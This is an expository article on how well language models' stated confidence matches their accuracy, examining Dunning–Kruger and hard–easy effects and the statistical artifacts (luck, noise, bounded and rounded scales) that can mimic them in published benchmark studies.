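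The finding still matters to anyone using these models. Because 59% of the claims were false, a program that always answered "false" would be right 59% of the time. The small Llama model did barely better than that and still gave a verdict on most claims. If its published extremes apply together, it was wrong about roughly 35% of all claims, compared with about 4% for GPT-4o. The result shows how readily the models commit to an answer, but not what probability they would give it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, already blurs this distinction by describing the result as smaller models showing "higher expressed confidence".

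The choice of judge can create a similar mismatch. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), language models scored their own and one another's assessments of merchant risk. GPT-5.1 scored itself 0.33 points lower than the other models scored it, and the paper compares such low self-scores from strong models to impostor syndrome. But GPT-5.1's scores for itself were only 0.01 points below those of human experts, or 0.09 when the outputs were anonymous. The paper acknowledges that the 0.33-point gap arose because most of the other models gave higher scores than the experts did.

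### A model that scored below chance

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy, two measures that share a unit. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 on four benchmarks, with 24,000 trials in total. Kimi K2 was right 23.3% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.726. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 75.4% of the time and had the lowest ECE, 0.122. Ghosh and Panday concluded that poorly performing models are markedly more overconfident.

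Across the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 92.6%, while average confidence ranged only from 74.0% to 99.9%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore mostly reflects accuracy. Judging roughly by these ranges, confidence varied about 0.3 times as much as accuracy. At that ratio, the gap would correlate at −0.96 with accuracy even if confidence and accuracy were unrelated. Confidence stays fairly flat without Kimi K2, so that part of the result does not depend on one model.

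The most accurate of the four models was not the best calibrated, so the main contrast depends heavily on Kimi K2, whose accuracy figures look wrong. On HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, a model chooses the most sensible of four endings for a short passage. Kimi K2 scored 6.6%. Random guessing averages 25%, and over about 1,500 trials it would almost always score between 21% and 29%. To score as low as 6.6% by choosing wrong endings, a model would have to identify the right endings and avoid them.

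Moonshot AI's own results are very different. Its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives 94.6% on HellaSwag for the base model, the version before training as a chat assistant, and 89.5% on MMLU for the assistant version. The base model's test used different prompts and scoring, so the HellaSwag figures aren't strictly comparable, but such differences are unlikely to explain an 88-point gap.

More likely, the software failed to find Kimi K2's answers in its output, the outputs were cut off, or the scoring was wrong. If the model's true accuracy was 94.6%, the procedure would have had to lose about 93% of its answers to produce a score of 6.6%. Even if the model had been guessing at random, the procedure would have had to lose about 74%. According to the technical report, Kimi K2 can write too much on hard reasoning tasks, which sometimes truncates its output. Ghosh and Panday describe Kimi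 K2 as a reasoning model with extended thinking but don't say which version they ran. The model page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* describes the assistant version as working "without long thinking".

Asking for a confidence rating doesn't seem enough to cause such a collapse. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), the later Kimi-K2.6 gave confidence ratings and still scored 91% and 92% on two standard sets of medical questions.

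ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy. Kimi K2 had a measured accuracy of 23.3% and an ECE of 72.6 points, so its average confidence was at most about 96%. If correct scoring would have put its accuracy around 90%, it was overconfident by no more than about 6 points, rather than as many as 73, and might not have looked like a poor performer.

The confidence figures contain errors as well. Ghosh and Panday report a standard deviation of 41.0 for one set of confidence ratings with a mean of 86.0, and 16.1 for another with a mean of 99.5. Both are impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. For any rating x on that scale, x² is at most 100x, so if the mean is m, the mean of the squares is at most 100m. The variance is the mean of the squares minus m², which gives

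maximum standard deviation = √(m × (100 − m))

On a scale of 0 to 100, the standard deviation for a given mean is largest when every rating is 0 or 100. This maximum is 34.7 for a mean of 86.0 and 7.1 for a mean of 99.5. A higher reported value could mean that some ratings fell outside the scale, that the means and standard deviations come from different data, or that the table contains misprints. This check can't show which explanation is right, so somebody should look at the raw ratings before relying on the averages.

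### How much luck a benchmark score contains

Luck in the test score could by itself produce part of the pattern in the studies of people. Luck matters much less for most of these models because they answer many more questions.

Suppose a model's true accuracy averages 0.70 and varies across domains, such as programming languages, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The variance of true accuracy is then 0.01. With n questions per domain, luck adds a variance of about 0.20/n, so

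reliability = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20/n)

The table shows how this affects a model whose stated confidence equals its true accuracy in every domain, so any gap in the last column is an artifact.

| Questions per domain | Reliability | Apparent overconfidence in the lowest-scoring quarter of domains |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.31 | about 16 points |
| 100 | 0.83 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.3 points |
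| 1,500 | 0.99 | 0.2 points |

The programming study had 1,000 questions for most languages but only 90 for the rarest, Ceylon, where luck could produce an apparent gap of two or three points. Ghosh and Panday had about 1,500 trials per combination. This kind of luck therefore cannot explain gaps of tens of points in either study. It affects comparisons between whole models even less, because they pool more questions and the models' true accuracies usually differ by more than domains do in this example.

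Claessens, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mankind, Self-Illusion and Medical Expertise of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a panel of models nine questions about COVID-19 from an earlier survey of people in Monaco. With so few questions, luck alone could produce a sizable Dunning–Kruger pattern unless the models differed greatly in what they knew.

Adding questions to a test does not correct a scoring failure. If the software discards most of a model's correct answers, a longer test gives a more precise estimate of accuracy, but the estimate is still too low.

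### Confidence that hardly follows accuracy

If luck contributes so little, and the units and scoring are sound, the pattern has to come from confidence that responds weakly to accuracy, and there is good evidence that confidence does respond weakly. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested several models on 2,487 questions from US medical exams. The median stated confidence ranged from 90 out of 100 for Llama 3.1-70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, and all the models consistently stated confidence above 80 whether their answers were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were significantly more likely to be above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. So the token probabilities contained some information about errors that the stated confidence did not reflect.

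Newer models' stated confidence can still be far from their accuracy. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models tried to name the author of a piece of writing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right only 5% of the time, whereas the Claude models understated their confidence. DeepSeek's average is much lower than anything in Ghosh and Panday's results, so stated confidence can fall well below the usual range on a very hard task and still be far too high.

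*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* provides the most useful comparison between weak and strong models. It reports accuracy and stated confidence for twelve models, ten of which are in the table.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 69.7 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 63.0 | −10.8 |
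| GPT-4 | 66.0 | 84.1 | +18.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4 | 57.3 | −6.1 |
| Llama OpenBio | 59.2 | 77.9 | +18.7 |
| Gemini | 59.1 | 86.5 | +27.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8 | 57.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 82.3 | +33.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4 | 80.0 | +31.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0 | 75.5 | +29.5 |

This looks like a strong Dunning–Kruger effect, since the more accurate models tended to state lower confidence. The study reports a correlation of −0.40 between accuracy and confidence in correct answers, with a p-value of 0.001. That p-value is too small for a correlation of this size across twelve models, so the study presumably treats each model's results in different medical fields as separate data points. Using overall confidence and one point per model, the correlation is −0.46 and the p-value about 0.14, so the downward trend could be chance. Comparisons within model families give the trend some support,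 because the larger Llama-3 and Qwen2 models were more accurate and much less confident than the smaller ones. However, GPT-4 was slightly more confident than GPT-3.5.

Weak models may also be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the six most accurate models, average confidence was 2.8 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.4 points in the other six. Both differences are tiny. To show a special deficit in self-assessment, researchers would need something like the measure of metacognitive efficiency that McIntosh and colleagues used with people.

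The three models in the middle of the table make it hard to attribute the pattern to competence alone. Llama OpenBio, Gemini and Qwen2-72B each answered correctly 58% to 59% of the time, but their average confidence was 78%, 87% and 58%, respectively. That is a range of 29 points, while the six more accurate models and the six less accurate ones differed by only about 8 points in average confidence.

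## Noisy confidence and the hard–easy effect

A single model's confidence can also track its accuracy only loosely from one question to the next. One simple reason is random error in the confidence it reports. Even if these errors average zero, they can make the model's most confident answers wrong more often than the reported confidence implies.

### Two ways to group the same answers

Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of being right on half its questions and a 0.8 chance on the other half. The confidence it reports on each question is that chance plus or minus 0.1, at random.

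| Stated confidence | Share of answers | True chance of being right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 0.8 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.6 or 0.8, equally often | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The overall gap is zero and the ECE is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.05. The overconfidence at the top is regression to the mean. The model reports 0.9 only when its true chance of being correct is 0.8 and the error is upward, so selecting the 0.9 answers selects upward errors. Grouping the same answers by their true probability removes the pattern, because confidence averages 0.6 on the 0.6 questions and 0.8 on the 0.8 questions.

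A stated confidence of 90% still misleads users, because 20% of those answers are wrong, twice as many as they would expect. But the model has no general bias toward certainty, so lowering every report by 0.1 is the wrong correction. It would fix the 0.9 answers but double the ECE to 0.10, because the 0.5 answers were already too low. The right correction is to move every report halfway toward 0.7. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* describes the traditional analysis of calibration curves as "debunked repeatedly". That is fair if the aim is to measure a bias in the judge, but the curve is still the right tool for finding out how far to trust a stated number.

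Psychologists used both groupings in separate lines of research and reached opposite conclusions. In studies of how people revise their opinions, researchers sorted judgments by the objective probability and found people too cautious. In studies of calibration, they sorted by the stated probability and found people overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data. It then reproduced both with a model in which people form a true judgment and report it with random error.

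A small change to the example also produces both results. Suppose the model reports either 0.6 or 0.8 and picks the wrong one a quarter of the time. Its answers at 0.8 are right 75% of the time, so it looks overconfident by 5 points. But on questions where its true chance of being right is 0.8, its average confidence is 0.75, so it looks underconfident by 5 points, and these are mostly the same answers. The model's reports can now err only downward when the true chance is 0.8 and only upward when it is 0.6, much as the ends of a probability scale restrict the errors of a judge who is nearly certain.

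Researchers seldom know the true probabilities, so Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, estimated them with a regression on features of the task. In one of the experiments they reanalyzed, 42 people stated their confidence before throwing a basketball at a hoop from seven distances. Across all shots, success rose with confidence. Once Budescu and Johnson accounted for distance and player, confidence no longer significantly predicted whether the ball went in. The players knew that long shots were hard but apparently could not tell which of their shots would miss. A language model's confidence could likewise be lower on harder tests without being lower on the questions it gets wrong within each test.

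Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) devised a way to check how much of the apparent overconfidence in a given study random error can explain. The researcher starts with an imaginary judge who is perfectly calibrated, adds random error to the judge's reports, works out how overconfident the judge would then look, and compares this with the real data. In the table above, error alone predicts that answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time. If they were right only 70% of the time, error would account for half of the 20-point shortfall and something else would have to explain the rest. Budescu, Wallsten and Au applied the method to a new study of people and found clear overconfidence beyond what error predicted. Two of the three had also written the 1994 paper, so they were not opponents of the error account.

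### Why hard tests look overconfident

The hard–easy effect appears when whole tests or sets of questions are compared. In the usual experiments, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and state a confidence between 50% and 100%. People tend to be overconfident on sets where they get fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of this effect comes from how the data are analyzed.

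One problem they identify, which they call linear dependency, is that the same test score is used twice, as it is in Dunning–Kruger plots. They imagine four sets of questions on which confidence and true accuracy are both exactly 0.75. By chance, the observed accuracies are 0.80, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.70. Confidence minus observed accuracy is then −0.05, +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05. This gap has a perfect negative correlation with observed accuracy, although the sets are equally hard. Their remedy, borrowed from Klayman and colleagues, is to split each set in two and use one half to measure difficulty and the other to measure the gap.

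Juslin and colleagues also separate two kinds of regression. Measurement regression comes from error in the observed averages and would vanish with enough data. Population regression would remain, because people's true average confidence on a topic is only loosely related to their true accuracy on it. A second experiment would therefore still find overconfidence on the same topics. But Juslin and colleagues doubt that this reflects a bias in how people process information. If people are overconfident on hard topics because they search their memory for supporting evidence, it is unclear why they would search for contrary evidence on easy topics.

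In 17 data sets from Juslin and colleagues' own laboratory, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. Splitting the questions into halves changed the slope from −0.63 to −0.42, and a further correction for the ends of the confidence scale brought it to −0.20. Juslin and colleagues call this near elimination of the effect. However, the 95% interval around the last figure is ±0.27, so a slope of −0.40 fits the data as well as a slope of zero. The interval is probably also too narrow, because the calculation used each data set twice, with the halves swapped.

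Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived a general condition for the effect. With d for the proportion correct on a test and f for average confidence,

cov(d, f − d) = sd(d) × [sd(f) × corr(d, f) − sd(d)]

This is the slope formula for Dunning–Kruger plots multiplied by the variance of the scores, and a negative value means a hard–easy effect. As with those plots, the value is negative whenever average confidence varies less than accuracy or is unrelated to the questions. As an example of unrelated confidence, Merkle cites the occasional undergraduate who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes.

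A perfect judge can show the effect too. Let t be the judge's true chance of being right on a question, and suppose that the judge reports t plus a random error with variance σ². Merkle assumes that all the tests draw their questions from the same pool, and finds that a hard–easy effect will appear if

σ² < E[t(1 − t)]

The right-hand side is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome. It is 0.167 if t is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, whereas estimates of σ² for people range from 0.015 to 0.03. For a judge who reports t exactly, σ² is zero, so luck in the scores is enough to produce the effect. Merkle concludes that nearly every realistic experiment will produce the effect, so researchers cannot use it to tell good judges from bad ones.

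This conclusion concerns only whether the effect appears. The effect should be smaller on longer tests because luck matters less, as with benchmark scores. Suppose a perfect judge's true accuracy averages 75% across tests, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the chances of a correct answer within each test were spread much as in Merkle's example, the slope would be about −0.2 with 50 questions per test and −0.02 with 1,000. A steep slope on large tests is therefore evidence that the judge is imperfect.

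### Eleven models on six question sets

The study behind the nine-point gap tested five models that their makers market as reasoning models and six "chat" models, all released in 2024 or 2025. On five of the question sets, Michael and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering. They kept only the questions that all eleven models answered in a usable form. The table shows averages across models, with gaps calculated before rounding.

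| Question set | Task | Questions | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia, four options | 995 | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 173 | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12.4 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10.5 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school exam | 86 | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25.5 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 751 | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7.2 |
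| HaluEval | Rating prewritten answers | 1,790 | 52.1 | 68.9 | +16.8 |

On average, the models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. But the sets differ in much more than difficulty, and results varied widely between models. On LSAT-AR, four models were right 95% to 97% of the time and were slightly underconfident on average. The other seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% stated confidence.

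BoolQ is a useful case because it resembles the two-option quizzes used in research on people. Juslin and colleagues proposed that overconfidence is clear evidence of a bias if it appears at all levels of accuracy, especially on question sets where people get more than 75% right, because the artifacts push toward underconfidence there. They found no study of people that met this standard with a representative sample of questions. On BoolQ, ten of the eleven models were overconfident, nine of them with accuracies between 78% and 85%. The exception was OpenAI's o3, which was right 86% of the time and stated 83% confidence. Random error and regression are therefore poor explanations for this result, although a faulty answer key or an unusual choice of questions could still contribute.

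### Difficulty set by the experimenter

Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. In a typical question, they state that an American man has lived to at least 25, then ask for a guess at his age at death and the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. They changed the person's sex and minimum age, and set the margin at 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

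They scored each guess against US Social Security life tables. For a guess k and a margin of r years, the chance of success is

p = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r

S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The score for a guess of 78 with a margin of 5 is therefore the probability that the person dies between ages 73 and 83. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the score of the best possible guess.

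The best guesses would have scored 56.8% on average. Llama 3.1-8B scored 48.4% and the other ten models all scored between 53% and 55%, so those ten were about equally good at guessing. They differed far more in their confidence. With the 1-year margin, the hardest level, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

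Michael and colleagues measured how well confidence responds to difficulty by calculating the slope of the overconfidence gap against difficulty. The slope is 0 if confidence falls as much as the chance of success. It is about 1 if a model's confidence is the same at every difficulty, because each one-point drop in the chance of success then adds a point to the gap.

| Model | Type | Mean confidence (%) | Slope |
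|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1 | 0.180 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8 | 0.604 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Chat | 72.0 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Chat | 59.9 | 0.941 |
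| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8 | 0.996 |

The average is 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models, so when the chance of success rose by 10 points, confidence rose by roughly 8 points in the reasoning models and 3 in the chat models. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only chat model within the reasoning models' range. It also got 97% on the logic puzzles, where the other chat models got 29% to 38%, so it may have been reasoning at length too.

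These slopes are free of the artifacts that Juslin et al. and Merkle describe. A LifeEval score is a probability rather than a right-or-wrong outcome, so chance does not affect it, and a perfect judge would have a slope of 0. The margin, age and sex determine a question's difficulty, so the questions are not sorted by how well the models did on them.

Random error in the reports is not a good explanation either. Sorting by difficulty amounts to sorting by true probability, and errors that average zero cancel out within each level of true probability. They cancel incompletely near the ends of the scale, because a report can't go below 0% or above 100%. But even errors with a variance of 0.02, which Juslin and colleagues estimated for people, would raise an average of 9.6% only to about 12%, and the models averaged 34.2%. Michael and colleagues attribute the hard–easy effect to confidence being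 a noisy signal of accuracy. On LifeEval this is right only if "noisy" means that confidence is loosely related to accuracy, because the models' average reports changed too little with difficulty.

Moore and Healy's quiz-taker overestimates her score on a hard quiz because she cannot tell exactly how hard it was. That explanation does not excuse these models' overconfidence, because each LifeEval question includes the margin. Even a rough estimate of how widely ages at death vary is enough to show that a guess is unlikely to be correct to within a year.

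Weak responsiveness is a real finding, at least for most of the chat models, but it does not imply a bias toward certainty. A straight line through the averages for the hardest and easiest levels crosses perfect calibration at about 66%, with confidence too high below that point and too low above it. The sign of the average gap therefore depends on the mix of questions. The chat models were overconfident by 13.7 points on average, but at their slope the gap would have been about zero if their best guesses had averaged 75% instead of 56.8%. The reasoning models had almost no gap, with 53.5% confidence and a score of 54.2%.

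The difference between the two types of model may be partly due to memorization. The life tables are public, and Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check each response for signs that the model had used them. It found clear use of specific table values in 50% to 72% of the responses from o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 35% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are four of the five models with the lowest slopes. Recalling a table is a legitimate way to be calibrated, but it reveals little about a model's confidence on questions that have no table.

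Excluding responses with such signs hardly changes the averages, which become 0.197 and 0.728, but it leaves only 35 to 45 questions each for o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Claude models provide better evidence because more of their questions remain. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of 0.177 on 692 questions and Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.990 on 731, so memorized tables are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

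### Measuring noise by asking again

Michael and colleagues ran every model except o3 at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next token each time. This almost eliminates random variation between runs, so those results don't show how much confidence ratings would vary at a higher temperature. A researcher can measure that variation by raising the temperature and asking for the same rating several times in separate conversations. People are harder to test this way because they remember their earlier answers.

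Suppose we ask the model whose reports are off by 0.1 in either direction to state its confidence in each answer twice. The variance of its reports is 0.02. The covariance between the first and second reports is 0.01, because they share only the true chance of being right. Their correlation is therefore 0.5, so half the variation in stated confidence is noise.

If the model is otherwise calibrated, accuracy should rise with stated confidence at a rate equal to this correlation. It does in the example, where accuracy rises by 20 points, from 60% to 80%, as confidence rises by 40. If a real model's accuracy rose more slowly than the correlation between its repeated reports predicted, noise between runs could not fully explain the slower rise. This comparison is a simple test related to the one Budescu, Wallsten and Au proposed. Averaging reports also reduces the effect of this noise. In the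 example, using the mean of four reports per answer would lower the ECE from 0.05 to about 0.03.

A researcher can sample a model's answers as well as its confidence. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) asks a model to estimate its chance of success before it answers, then compares the estimate with the share of correct answers in repeated attempts at the same question. That share approximates the true probability of success, so the researcher can group questions by it. With 20 attempts, however, the standard error is about 10 points when the true rate is 70%. To avoid linear dependency, the researcher should use one set of attempts to sort the questions and another to measure the gap between estimated and actual success.

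Another problem, which more attempts will not solve, arises when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Its success rate is then 0%, even if 70% was a sensible level of confidence given what it knew. When a model's answers never vary, grouping questions by success rate means sorting them by whether the model was right, and even a calibrated model looks overconfident on the questions it got wrong. LifeEval avoids this problem because its probabilities come from life tables.

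Noise between runs seems modest in the few studies that report it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) used models' stated probabilities to estimate how the models weigh different kinds of error. Averaging five reports per case instead of using one changed the typical estimate by less than 2%. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that models' ratings of climate statements were largely consistent across runs at temperature 1, although the models were judging how confident human experts were.

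Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that repeated probability judgments vary most when their average is near the middle of the scale and least near the ends. They relate this to the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. In this theory a person brings to mind N cases, counts the x cases in which the event happens, and combines the count with a prior of strength β. The average of the resulting belief is

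(x + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 4 and β = 1, events with true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 get average estimates of 0.23 and 0.77. The small sample makes single estimates noisy and also pulls them toward 0.5. Averaging many estimates removes the noise but not the pull, so such a process could produce weak responsiveness like that on LifeEval.

Repeating one prompt also misses the error that comes from its wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model's scores for 20 responses did not change between runs. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, as it would be for a bad judge whose scores were equally stable. The paper therefore varies the wording of the instructions and estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from the wording.

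Meyer and colleagues found that models' stated confidence changed between equivalent prompts. If the errors follow a bell curve, these changes imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.04 to 0.07 per report. For people, the figure from Juslin and colleagues corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.14. The models' smaller errors still matter near a cutoff. When Meyer and colleagues accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, changing the prompt reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions.

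Other models' confidence ratings are much less stable. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests include models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, reports a correlation of only 0.126 between the ratings from two prompt formats. The researchers had set 0.60 as the minimum for treating stated confidence as a stable property of a model. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' ratings agree better across prompts.

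Stable confidence ratings can still be useless for finding errors. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify the age of a text's author. The models differed widely and very consistently in their average confidence, but for five of the six, confidence in a particular answer either didn't predict whether it was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

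## Bounded and rounded confidence scales

Random errors in stated confidence do not fully cancel near the ends of the scale, so they can create apparent bias.

Suppose a model has a 97% chance of being right on each question, and random error with a standard deviation of 10 points affects its reports. Without a limit, about 38% of the reports would be above 100. If the model says 100 in those cases, its average report is about 94.3, so it looks underconfident by 2.7 points. If its true chance is 3%, the floor at 0 has the opposite effect, and its average report is about 5.7. For a true chance t and errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the amount lost at the top is

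loss = σ × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))], where z = (100 − t) / σ

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. The same formula with z = t / σ gives the amount gained at the bottom. The table shows average reports for three sizes of error, the middle one being the estimate for people from Juslin and colleagues.

| True chance | Error of 10 points | Error of 14 points | Error of 30 points |
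|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.7 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| 23% | 23.0 | 23.3 | 26.8 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 97% | 94.3 | 92.8 | 86.5 |

The judge in this table has no bias but looks overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Unless the errors are very large, this happens only on questions near the ends of the scale.

### Predicting exam grades

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) argue in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that the bounds of the scale explain the whole effect. They studied 665 economics students in Moscow who took a statistics exam with a maximum grade of 100. Halfway through, the students predicted their grades, and those who came within 3 points earned a bonus point.

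The first model, a censored (tobit) model, assumes that each student's underlying prediction is their actual grade plus random error, and that the student reports 0 if this is below 0 and 100 if it is above 100. But no student actually predicted 0 or 100, so a second version replaces values beyond a bound with random values inside it. Magnus and Peresetsky report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect is a statistical artifact that "does not reflect human nature".

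The fit depends on the method used to estimate the size of the errors. Maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the individual predictions most probable, gives a standard deviation of 12.7 points. This agrees with the raw data, where the difference between prediction and grade had a standard deviation of 12.0 to 13.1 points each year, but the resulting curve fits poorly at high grades. The near-perfect fit comes from least squares, which brings the curve as close as possible to the smoothed average predictions. It requires a standard deviation of 29.6 points.

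For students with a grade of 80, the maximum-likelihood estimates imply an average prediction of about 78. The least-squares estimates imply about 69, which is close to what these students predicted. Errors of a realistic size therefore explain only about 2 of the 11 points by which they underestimated themselves. Only 14% of the students scored above 60, so the averages for high grades are uncertain. Magnus and Peresetsky introduced random bounds because nobody predicts zero, but the least-squares estimates imply that about 9% of students with a grade of 40 would.

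Both versions assume that underlying predictions rise by one point for each point of the grade. If predictions rise more slowly, as in the regression account that McIntosh and colleagues favor, the same shape appears without such large errors. Luck in the second half of the exam would add to the pattern, since the students made their predictions before seeing that half.

Magnus and Peresetsky also subtracted each year's average error before fitting the model. Students overestimated their grades by 5.2 points on average in 2017 and underestimated them by 2.8 to 3.7 points in the other three years. The subtraction sets all four average errors to zero, so the model can explain the shape of the curve but can't show whether students were overconfident overall.

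### Floors and ceilings on AI tests

A model's accuracy limits how overconfident or underconfident it can be. Ghosh and Panday recorded 23% accuracy for Kimi K2. At that accuracy, a model can be overconfident by up to 77 points but underconfident by at most 23. At 95% accuracy, the limits are 5 and 95 points. A model that picked its confidence at random from the whole scale would average 50%, so it would look overconfident by 27 points at 23% accuracy and underconfident by 45 points at 95% accuracy. *Prevalence of Dunning-Kruger effect in first semester medical students* acknowledges the same limitation in its results, since students with high grades have less room to overestimate them.

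On multiple-choice tests, the lowest sensible confidence is above zero. If a question has k options and their probabilities sum to 1, the most probable option has a probability of at least 1/k. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question should therefore state 25% confidence. Michael and colleagues took the most probable option as the model's answer, so its confidence could not fall below 50% on BoolQ or 25% on SciQ. A model scored this way will always look overconfident on any group of questions where its accuracy is below 1/k. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) accounts for this minimum in a four-class task by computing calibration error over confidences from 0.25 to 1.

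On two-option quizzes, people's confidence starts at 50%. Juslin and colleagues calculated that random error in the reports would make an otherwise calibrated person look about 6 points overconfident on a test with 50% accuracy and about 6 points underconfident on one with 100% accuracy. The slope of overconfidence against accuracy would be −0.22, about a third of the −0.63 in their own data.

The chance floor can also make a poor baseline. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets

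0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

Five of the fifteen models scored worse than the guesser. But a calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% would also score worse, at 0.24, because the Brier score penalizes uncertainty as well as miscalibration. So scoring worse than the guesser does not show that a model is overconfident.

The ends of the scale cannot explain high confidence at low accuracy. Suppose a model reports its true chance t plus an error that is equally likely to be upward or downward. Even if the errors are enormous, half the reports will be at 100 and half at 0, for an average of 50. On questions where the true chance is below 50%, average confidence therefore stays below 50%. The average distance between the reports and the true chance is at most

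½ × (100 − t) + ½ × t = 50 points

Apart from sampling luck, the model's ECE cannot exceed this either.

*MSQA* (2026) tests models on factual questions from many languages and cultures. When they stated more than 90% confidence, most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. Qwen3-Next had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 68.2 points, DeepSeek-V3.2 had 58.9 and Doubao-2.0-lite had 56.8. GPT-5.2-high had the lowest, at 34.1, but random errors could explain even that only if their standard deviation were at least 34 points. A ceiling at 100 lowers the average reported confidence, so it can hide some overconfidence but cannot create it.

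### Rounding and favorite numbers

Rounding to the nearest multiple of 5 changes a reported confidence by at most 2.5 points, and the changes up and down mostly cancel. They don't cancel at the top of the scale, where everything from 97.5 upward becomes 100. If a calibrated model's unrounded confidence is spread evenly between 97.5 and 100, the answers it reports at 100 are right 98.75% of the time, so it looks overconfident by 1.25 points. Rounding alone therefore cannot produce a nine-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

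Models also cluster their reports on a few numbers, which can have a much larger effect. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that stated confidence usually came in multiples of 5, mostly between 80 and 100. The chat models gave multiples of 5 in 91% of their LifeEval reports. Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found that fewer than 1% of the token probabilities were multiples of 5. The rounding therefore seems to happen when the model puts its confidence into words.

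In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured how often each of six models gave its most common confidence score, and how often its answers with that score were correct. They tested the models on general multiple-choice questions (MMLU), math problems (GSM8K) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

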